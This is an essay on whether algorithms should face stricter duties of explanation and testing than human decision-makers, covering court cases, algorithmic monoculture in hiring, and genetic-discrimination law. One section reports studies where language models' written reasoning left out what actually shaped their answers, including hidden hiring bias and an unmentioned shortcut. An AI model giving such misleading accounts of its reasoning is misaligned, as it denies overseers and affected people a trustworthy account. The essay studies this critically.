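The simplest form of opacity is secrecy, where the vendor knows how the voice model works but keeps the method as a trade secret. Another is complexity. Even a vendor who published everything might be unable to say in words why one recording scored 20%, because training set the values of millions of numbers in the model and nobody chose them. The employer may also give the candidate a wrong reason, telling her that she paused too long when the score depended on something else.

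She can face the same obstacles with the equally accurate manager. He may refuse to discuss his reasons, be unable to describe the signs he relies on, or sincerely name the wrong ones.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can observe their own reasoning. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which something changed people's judgments without their realising it. In one, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. The writers moved towards the view they had defended, but when the researchers asked what they had believed a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

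Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by naming whatever they think usually causes that sort of choice. The explanation is right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. A manager who rejects a candidate for arriving an hour late probably knows why. If her slow speech put him off and he blames her "lack of energy", he may believe that explanation even though it is wrong.

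According to Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, researchers constantly cited the 1977 article, but no experimental programme followed it up. Their own, more direct method is to ask someone which of two photographed faces is more attractive, secretly hand over the other photograph, and ask for the reasons. Many people don't notice the swap and explain why they like a face they have just turned down. But little depends on a choice between strangers' faces, so the result may exaggerate how often a hiring panel with notes would invent its reasons.

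Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use a similar view of the mind to attack what they call a double standard. They point out that loan officers rely partly on how much they like an applicant in the first few seconds. Judges may decide what outcome is fair and then look for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was truthful. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that such a rule would keep better tools out of the fields that would gain most from them, while human decision-makers in those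 fields went on giving much looser reasons.

Zerilli and colleagues object to the form of a right to an explanation, not to the right itself. When someone asks why Mary stayed in on Saturday, a good answer describes her aim of saving for a house, not her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour through beliefs and aims the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think software should meet the same standard, and give the example of a car insurer that tells a customer she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

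As an exception to their argument, they think a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because regulators should want the best it can do. The bail studies are some evidence that AI meets the accuracy condition, at least where the algorithm did better than most judges.

People may demand more of algorithms because they overestimate how well they understand one another, according to research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society. This would explain why a rejected candidate might accept "not a good fit" from a manager but feel cheated by the same words from a program.

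### The case for asking more of software

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend holding algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than humans. They start from a principle that their opponents accept: anyone who makes important decisions should make them as transparent as they reasonably can. Engineers can inspect a program's design far better than neuroscientists can inspect a brain, so programs can be made more transparent. People are also more responsible for what a program does than for what another person does, because they build programs and can change them.

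Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, which killed 189 people. The stability software on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor had reported the wrong angle. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. An explanation in Mary's terms, that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing, would not have helped.

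Günther and Kasirzadeh add that some models have no explanation in Mary's terms. A network that recognises dogs may rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel colours that matches no human concept. Engineers can build a simpler model that imitates the network and explain that instead, but they can't confirm that the two work the same way.

Both points are sound, but after the crash, investigators and engineers needed the details of the sensor's wiring, while the passengers' families could do little with them. A rejected candidate is in a similar position to the families, so the argument supports letting inspectors examine a system's design more than it supports giving applicants longer explanations. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. To examine a manager's mind as thoroughly as a program, a regulator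 would have to intrude on him in ways that few people would accept.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, that does not settle the concern about AI. One reason for doubt is that AI and people can be opaque in different ways. The candidate can anticipate much of what an interviewer will notice but not what a voice model measures. Equal opacity is also a poor reason to regulate neither. If managers cannot explain their rejections either, a legislature might reasonably require more of managers.

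### Running the model again

A model can be easier to question than a person, even when nobody understands how the model works, because an investigator can run it again with one input changed. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, accept that algorithms are opaque, "not just cognitively but even mathematically". They argue that the ambiguity of human decisions makes discrimination extremely hard to prove, and that an algorithm can supply evidence that no human decision provides.

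Suppose the candidate is 58 and the employer says that her long pauses produced the 20% score. An investigator makes two altered copies of her recording. In one, software makes her voice sound like a 35-year-old's and leaves the words and pauses alone. In the other, the voice stays the same but the pauses are shorter. The results, which are invented, might be these:

| Recording | Risk score |
|---|---|
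| Original | 20% |
| Younger-sounding voice, same words and pauses | 8% |
| Same voice, shorter pauses | 18% |

The employer's explanation was wrong, because the pauses hardly affected her score and most of it came from how old she sounds. Cross-examination could not establish the basis for a manager's judgment so directly.

A result from one recording could be a fluke, so the investigator should repeat the test on several hundred. Some models also give slightly different answers to identical inputs, and running the original several times shows how much of a difference is noise. A harder problem is that age changes both the sound of a voice and the timing of its pauses. If the investigator leaves the pauses alone, some of the effect of age stays in the score, but if she shortens them, she may also remove a real sign of illness. An artificially altered voice may also be unlike anything in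 the training data, so that the model reacts to the alteration. The investigator therefore also needs to compare the scores of real older and younger speakers with what later happened to them.

The test alone can't settle the legal question either. Dementia is more common in older people, so even a well-calibrated model would give older speakers higher scores. American law generally forbids employers to reject older applicants because of their age, even when age is a good predictor.

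Researchers can test human employers in a similar way by sending out matched applications that differ only in the name. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in Boston and Chicago in the early 2000s, and applications with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. This kind of experiment shows that employers as a group discriminate, but it seldom shows whether a particular manager discriminated against a particular candidate.

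Kleinberg and colleagues warn that algorithms bring these benefits only if the law imposes suitable requirements. For the voice model, the vendor would have to keep the version that scored the candidate, the employer would have to keep her recording, and an outsider would need permission to run that version on the recording. The woman in Herbosch's example, whom a ranking program rejected because it favoured men, had no such access. If a vendor retrains its model every month and deletes the old version, a rejected candidate has less evidence than a manager's testimony would give her.

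### Reasons written by language models

Older scoring programs gave a number without reasons. A language model can read an interview transcript and write a page of fluent reasons for its recommendation, which seems to solve the problem of complexity. Researchers have tested whether the model's recommendation is actually based on those reasons, mostly by running the model again.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one suggested, an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are several generations old, and a planted hint is an artificial test.

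In a more realistic test, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked leading models to decide which applicants to interview and varied the race and gender that the applications suggested (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). When the instructions included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias, but an investigator who changed the names would have found it quickly.

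In other work at Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, the model gave the usual explanation instead of the true one.

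Training can make written reasons less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Afterward, the model openly discussed shortcuts less often and left a larger share of them unmentioned.

A model's written reasoning can still be informative. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggle to hide what they are doing when a task is hard enough that they need to write out their steps. Judging an interview rarely requires this, because a model can form an opinion of a candidate first and write the reasons afterward. Until somebody tests those reasons, the candidate should trust them about as much as she would trust the manager's.

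### What courts have required

Courts have so far dealt mainly with secrecy. Wisconsin's corrections department used COMPAS to plan supervision and treatment. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing judge's file included a warning that COMPAS risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison anyone. The judge nevertheless cited Loomis's score, along with the seriousness of the crime and his record on supervision, when ruling out probation.

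Loomis argued that the trade secret prevented him from checking whether the score was accurate. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that the score had only corroborated other findings and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other factors independently supported it.

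The court required a warning instead of ordering the company to disclose its method. Any report to a sentencing judge that contains a COMPAS score must list the tool's limitations in writing, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that, among these limitations, the justices were concerned about how the risk factors correlate with race and noted that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population. The warning may make judges more careful, but it doesn't help a defendant find out whether his own score is wrong.

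It is also odd that the ruling accepted the judge's statement that the score had made no difference, since this is the kind of report about one's own reasoning that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. Nobody could sentence Loomis a second time to check that statement, but an expert could have checked the software without learning its formula, by entering Loomis's answers again with one of them changed.

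European law gives people more. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When the customer, whom the court calls CK, asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy and told her only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that contradicted the assessment by showing very good credit.

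The Vienna court that heard the case appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the data, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert thought the company should also supply a list of scores it had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

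By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The company must make clear which of the person's data it used, and it can't plead that the system is too complicated to explain. The court suggested that a company might tell the customer how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is similar to the insurer's remark about night driving that Zerilli and his colleagues recommend.

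The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret must now give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest against the company's and decides how much the customer may see.

This arrangement suits the problem in CK's case. She could not have discovered from a well-written letter that the score she received was not the one the phone company had used, but a regulator with both scores could. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual result and why the two scores differed, although it left the Vienna court to establish the facts and apply the ruling.

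The right covers only automated decisions, a category that the same court had extended to some credit scores in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. CK could not have used the right if a clerk in the phone shop had turned her away on a hunch.

### Which duties opacity justifies

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, and the European approach removes it with little harm to the vendor. Protecting a trade secret is a reason to limit who sees the vendor's method, but not to withhold it from a judge.

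Complexity alone doesn't justify a duty to explain a model's inferences, any more than it does for a blood test. When someone can compare a model's predictions with what happened, a duty to test the model helps the people it scores more than an explanation would. Neither duty seems worthwhile for a film recommendation or a web search, where a bad result wastes a few minutes.

An explanation is useful when the person can do something with it, such as correct a wrong address, appeal or drive less at night. The public seems to make a similar distinction. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that British citizens' juries valued accuracy above explanation in health care but not in the other situations they considered. In the paper's own workshops, with 60 people in four countries, participants also wanted what it calls "negotiability", the chance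 to have someone look beyond the formal criteria. The groups were small and the scenarios hypothetical, but an explanation without a second look would not have satisfied these participants.

None of this makes an explanation less useful to someone rejected by a manager. If an employer owes applicants reasons, that duty should apply whether a person or a machine assessed the interview. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a German law blog, proposes the same for public agencies. An agency that uses AI would explain its decision in ordinary language, to the standard that already applies to officials, and would remain fully responsible for it. The weakness is that an official, or more quickly a language model, can write a good justification for a result that was reached in some other way.

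The duty to test an inference should depend on whether it came from software or a person. A regulator can rerun software, so the law can require vendors to keep old versions and inputs and to let an outsider run them. It would make no sense to require the same of a manager. Software should carry the heavier duty because it is easier to examine than people are, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about black boxes.

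The extra cost could still push employers back to unaided managers, as in the lending example. Storing recordings and old versions of a model costs much less than a full audit, but it also means keeping sensitive data for longer. A legislature could reduce the incentive to switch by making every large employer report its rejections by age and sex, whatever method it uses. Those figures could show that a firm's managers were turning away older people at an unusual rate, though not why a particular candidate was rejected.

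## Scale and permanence

A candidate could not tell from one employer's rejection figures whether the next employer would reject her too. If ten employers rely on the same voice model, the same mistake could lead all of them to reject her, whereas a mistake by one employer's manager would lose her only that job. The model's score may also still be on file years later, when she applies for something else.

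### One model and ten employers

Suppose a well-qualified candidate applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of qualified candidates (the figures are invented). If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If they all use one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 1 in 5, because the other nine decisions repeat the first.

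Human managers' errors are not fully independent either. Suppose one qualified candidate in ten has a stammer that puts interviewers off, and each employer wrongly rejects these candidates 65% of the time and the others 15% of the time. The average is still 20%, but the chance that all ten employers reject a qualified candidate rises to about 1 in 740.

| How the ten employers decide | Average wrongful rejections per candidate | Rejected by none | Rejected by all ten |
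|---|---|---|---|
| Independent managers | 2 | 11% | 1 in 10 million |
| Managers who share a prejudice | 2 | 18% | 1 in 740 |
| One shared model | 2 | 80% | 1 in 5 |

A regulator who checked each employer's error rate would find 20% everywhere and see no difference between the three rows.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022) that an employer who rejects someone for a silly reason does not wrong that person merely by being arbitrary, because an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. In their view, the moral problem begins when one system applies the same silly reason across much of a job or credit market, so that a person has nowhere else to go. They think this is objectionable even if the people shut out have no race, sex or other protected trait in common. A sensible criterion can also be objectionable if it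 shuts people out so widely that an employer's convenience no longer justifies it.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the ten-employer calculation relies on a hidden assumption that each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed line, so using separate models results in more jobs. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one either way. In their example, three candidates compete for one job at each of two firms. With one shared ranking, a given candidate goes jobless if ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings, or 1 in 3. With separate rankings, the candidate goes jobless in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is also 1 in 3.

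The reply works well for hiring, where a firm that rejects one candidate usually takes another. It is weaker for loans and public benefits. A bank can lend to everyone who clears its threshold, and a benefits agency is supposed to pay everyone who is entitled, so a shared mistake can leave more people with nothing. Hedden and Raghavan's example also covers only one round of hiring. If the same candidates apply again next year and the shared model has not changed, the same person comes last again. Hedden and Raghavan point out that firms regularly experiment with their algorithms, which would reduce this problem by an amount that depends on how much the new versions differ from the old ones.

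Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared model wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a group of employers can make worse decisions overall by adopting one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the method each used before. With separate methods, one firm may spot a good candidate whom another undervalued. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one, which would keep most of that information, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

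### How alike real models are

Few markets depend on a single model, so it matters a lot how often different models make the same mistakes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term outcome homogenization for cases where particular people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. The paper measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. For the ten employers using one model, the result would be about 2 million.

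In experiments with census and credit records, models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples from the same population. The overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups can miss it. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, the failures of models built from scratch overlapped more than those of models adapted from a shared one.

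*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence from real job applications. It used data from pymetrics, a company that has applicants play online games and uses the results to recommend them or not. The data cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had that rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 1 in 6,000 people who applied for ten positions would be rejected for all of them. The actual figure was 1 in 25. This estimate is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the paper's more careful comparison also found more overlap in rejections than chance would produce.

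Some of the 4% may have suited none of the jobs, so their rejections were not necessarily mistakes. To check, the researchers ran every applicant through every model, which they could do because the same input always gives the same output. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

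For a human comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison probably understates how often human employers reject the same people, because invented applications lack many of the quirks on which real employers might agree.

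The pymetrics data also show that a vendor's overall figures can hide disparities in individual positions. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. In about 11% of positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants.

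Language models from competing companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models' wrong answers matched more often, even when different companies had built the models. The models tested are now old, but that pattern suggests newer models' errors may overlap at least as much.

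Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Breaking up a dominant vendor, which Creel and Hellman recommend, might therefore achieve less than they hoped.

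The simulation also supports Hedden and Raghavan. When each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could take only one job, hired applicants got employers they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people and those people could choose. However, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, compared with about seven times as likely when they chose at random. This smaller advantage from applying widely is good for people who cannot do so, and bad for someone like the candidate, whose main hope is that the next firm will judge her differently.

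### Three public failures

Governments have made the largest well-documented mistakes of this kind, since people can't take their claims to a competing benefits agency. In October 2013, Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to handle unemployment claims. According to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, its algorithm flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent over the next two years, and about 85% of those flags, or roughly 34,000, were wrong. Because the state imposes heavy penalties for unemployment fraud, the agency's revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million.

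Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then truthfully reported no income while claiming benefits for the other six. The system would assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight, treat her reports as false and demand repayment unless she could prove otherwise. The government conceded in 2019 that this method had no legal basis. It had claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from around 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million.

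Dutch tax officials wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to choose which claims to investigate, and a foreign nationality raised a parent's risk score. Officials then stopped payments and often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Some families lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

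Human clerks following a bad rule could have done much of this. The Dutch model was used to select whom to investigate, but people decided to demand full repayment, and judges upheld that strict reading of the law until 2019. Robodebt's formula can be worked out on a calculator, and Australian officials sometimes averaged incomes before the scheme, though usually after trying to get payslips. In the 1930s, American housing officials gave mortgage underwriters a manual that gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with Black residents, and underwriters across the country applied it by hand for decades. The ten-employer calculation is the same whether the employers share a manual or a model.

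Australian staff had been checking about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, but the automated system sent up to 20,000 letters a week. At the old pace, officials would have needed more than 20 years to reach 433,000 people, and in that time a court case over the method would probably have forced the agency to stop. A clerk who asks for payslips may also notice that the formula gives absurd results, although managers can ignore staff who complain, as they did in Australia.

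Michigan's MiDAS system allows a direct but imperfect comparison. Psyche reports that when people worked with MiDAS, about 44% of their fraud findings were wrong, roughly half the error rate of the algorithm alone. But those people were using the system's output and may have handled different sorts of claims, so the figure does not show how accurate clerks would have been without it.

Mistakes on this scale also call for a different remedy. An individual appeal corrects one case, and the people most likely to appeal are those with time, money and confidence, whether or not they have the strongest cases. The essay in Psyche recommends mandatory audits or an ombudsman who can examine the whole system. An audit of a few hundred fraud flags would have exposed an 85% error rate within weeks, and it would also have worked if human staff had made the flags by following a manual.

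### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case about a shared hiring system is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that companies use to handle job applications, and some of its features compare applicants with the job description. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

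The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), by Judge Rita Lin, allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. Workday objected that there could be hundreds of millions of them. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, the company had said that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system. Judge Lin replied that the alleged breadth of the discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She reasoned that everyone in the group was challenging one policy, Workday's recommendation system, so the same evidence could show whether it disadvantaged older people.

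Applicants rejected by individual managers would find it much harder to sue together than applicants rejected by a shared model. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotion, largely because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion. The court said that a biased test given to every applicant would have been different. A shared model can spread a mistake further than any manager, but it can also give the people it harms a practical way to challenge it together.

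Workday now disputes that its customers share one system. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). On 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes covering race, sex and disability. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that employers make the hiring decisions. It also says there is no evidence that the software ever scored most of the people in the age group.

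Workday says the applicants' statements describe the same rejections and lack of response from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the software may not have caused the rejections. But the statements come only from people who chose to join the lawsuit, and they cannot replace a comparison of older and younger applicants. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert made no such comparison because the data the parties obtained do not include ages. Judge Lin has set a hearing for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

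### How an inference outlasts its purpose

Unlike her genes, the candidate's score can change, but in practice it may not be updated. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results if the person applies for another position within 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a fever would be judged on those results in every application for almost eleven months, even if each job has its own model.

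Software stores its judgments by default. A manager who interviewed the candidate would probably forget her within weeks, and his impression would leave the firm when he did. But human judgments can last as long as scores when people write them down. A doctor who notes that a patient seems to be seeking drugs may influence every colleague who opens the file, and some will copy the remark into their own notes.

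Copies make an inference harder to remove. If a data broker sells the candidate's score to five firms and then deletes its own record, the five copies remain. European law requires an organisation that erases data to tell recipients about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But a buyer that has already used the score in its own report may have no data labelled as hers to delete.

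Later models can also learn from earlier ones. To build a model for an employer, pymetrics uses the game results of at least 50 people who already do the job as examples of success, and compares them with random profiles from its database. If an earlier model helped to choose those employees, the new model learns partly from that model's choices. Deleting the old scores would not change this, because the people it helped to choose would still work there. American regulators have occasionally required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete users' photographs and the face-recognition models it had built with them.

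### Predictions that come true because someone made them

Acting on an inference can also make it come true. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 16% of a group of borrowers will default, so the lender charges them 24% interest instead of 8%. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the monthly payment rises from about $313 to about $392. If 10 in 100 of these borrowers would have defaulted on the lower payment and 16 in 100 default on the higher one (the default rates are invented), the prediction is correct, but the lender's higher rate caused 6 of every 16 defaults.

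An accuracy test would not catch this, because the model predicted that 16% would default and 16% did. To find the problem, the lender would have to charge some randomly chosen borrowers in the group the lower rate and see how many repaid. Few lenders want to do that, and a regulator who requires accurate predictions without asking how the lender used them may reward the model.

People make self-fulfilling predictions without any model. When doctors judge that a patient in a coma will not recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the judgment looks correct. In a 1960s experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to make rapid progress, though they had picked those pupils at random. Some of the younger pupils they picked then gained more on intelligence tests than their classmates. Later studies have mostly found smaller effects,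 but the mechanism is the same as the lender's.

A shared model makes this kind of error harder to discover. If one manager wrongly thinks the candidate will become ill, another firm may hire her, and her years of good work there are evidence that he was wrong. If every firm rejects her because of the same score, nobody gets that evidence. Hedden and Raghavan describe a related weakness: firms sharing one algorithm tend to favour familiar types of candidate and learn little about others. Meanwhile, the candidate goes two years without a job. The next model may count that gap against her, and she cannot have it corrected because the record is accurate.

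### Rights over a stored inference

Someone who wants to challenge an old inference must first find out that it exists. In March 2022 California's attorney general issued a formal opinion that the state's privacy law entitles people to see inferences a business has drawn about them internally, if the business drew them from personal information and used them to build a profile of the person. This holds even when the underlying facts came from public records. The business does not have to reveal its algorithm, but it must justify withholding the inference itself as a trade secret.

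People who can see an inference about themselves may not be able to have it deleted. California's general right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which excludes a dementia risk that the firm worked out itself. The candidate could have the firm delete her recording and still find the 20% in its files. The state's separate Delete Act is broader for data brokers, which since August 2026 have had to act on deletion requests that residents send to all of them at once.

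Time limits can be applied without deciding whether an inference was right. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, credit agencies generally may not report most adverse information after seven years, or bankruptcies after ten. Congress applied these limits even to accurate information, such as a record of a bill that has gone unpaid for eight years. Scores based on credit reports then change as old items drop out. The limits do not cover reports for jobs paying $75,000 or more, or a lender's own files.

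The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in case C-26/22, decided in December 2023 on the same day as its ruling on the credit scores of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A court had released two Germans from their remaining debts after insolvency. Germany's public register deletes that information after six months so that people can start again, but SCHUFA had copied it and kept it for three years. The Court of Justice held that a private agency may not keep the information longer than the public register does, and that people can demand its erasure after that.

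Both rules apply whether a person or a machine uses the information, so a loan officer reading a file gets no more of it than a scoring program does. The rules govern data, but they also reduce how long any inference that depends on the data can last.

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies from January 2027, someone who loses a job, loan or benefit after an automated system influenced the decision can correct inaccurate personal data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". California's new rules on automated decisions do not mention correction, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), although the state's privacy law contains a general right to it.

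Colorado has a good reason for its exclusion. Staying healthy would not prove the candidate's 20% wrong, and a right to replace it with a number she prefers would make every score useless. But the exclusion goes too far when a score rests on a mistake. If the firm scored somebody else's recording under her name, she can have the recording corrected and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a person to reconsider the rejection. The statute does not, however, require the firm to withdraw or recalculate the 20%. A narrower exclusion would protect the firm's judgment but require it to recompute any score whose inputs turned out to be false. The same duty could apply to a manager's written assessment, though he would have to reconsider it himself rather than rerun a calculation.

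Colorado also requires firms to keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision. Investigators need these records to rerun a model, so deleting everything immediately would protect the candidate's privacy but destroy her evidence. A legislature could let firms keep the records for disputes but forbid them to use the score in any new decision after a fixed period, perhaps a year. The ban would have to cover the recording too, because a firm could use it to calculate a new score in seconds.

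## What happened under laws that single out genetic information

GINA, which Congress passed in 2008, limits both what employers and insurers can find out about people's genes and what they can do with the information. The law can now be judged by court cases, complaints and surveys, and other governments have tried different designs.

### What GINA covers and omits

According to Areheart and Roberts (2019), in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, Congress passed GINA mainly to persuade people to take genetic tests. Many people avoided the tests for fear of losing a job or health insurance, so Congress regulated employers and health insurers but not most other businesses. It acted before there was much evidence of discrimination. Most of the discrimination stories in the congressional record were anecdotes, and no cases had been reported under earlier state laws.

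The act counts family history as genetic information because an employer can use it in place of a test. Firing a woman because her sister has breast cancer is much the same as firing her because her sister carries a BRCA1 mutation. The definition covers relatives as distant as first cousins once removed and does not require the information to predict illness. An employer can break the law just by asking for this information, even if the worker refuses to answer.

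These laws also have wide gaps. In most states, life insurers, banks, landlords and schools may still use genetic information. An illness that a person already has doesn't count as genetic information, even if a gene caused it. GINA also excludes claims of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others. For example, some genes linked to height may also raise the risk of heart disease, so a maximum height for a job could shut out many people who carry them, and they could not sue under GINA over that effect.

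Congress left the question of disparate impact to a commission that should have met in 2014, but nobody had convened it by 2019. Jennifer Wagner, a lawyer and anthropologist, has called the matter Congress's unfinished business.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then made most of GINA's insurance rules redundant. It barred health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health, whatever the cause. The Task Force on Genetic Information and Insurance had recommended something similar in 1993. The act also protects people who already have symptoms, whom GINA's insurance rules leave out, and Clayton and colleagues credit it with avoiding the gaps that gene-only laws leave. GINA's insurance rules still matter mainly because they stop health insurers from asking about genes.

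### Forty-eight cases

Areheart and Roberts searched two legal databases for federal decisions that named GINA and were issued between November 2009, when its employment rules took effect, and June 2018. They found 288 decisions, of which 184 involved a claim under the act. In about 60% of those, the plaintiff had offered no facts that could support the claim. Excluding these, and counting each lawsuit once however many rulings it produced, left 48 cases.

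Most of the 48 plaintiffs alleged discrimination, and 26 had lost their jobs. Twelve complained that an employer had unlawfully asked for genetic information, and seven complained that an employer had disclosed it. Five had suffered no obvious penalty at work. Very few had been turned down for a job, perhaps because applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

No plaintiff won by showing that an employer had acted on the result of a genetic test, which is what Congress most wanted to prevent. Areheart and Roberts say they found no case that even alleged it, but that is less certain because their own footnotes cite two that came close. In one, an employer fired a worker the day after her test, before it could have known the result. In the other, a worker claimed that his boss had relied on test results, but a judge found this implausible.

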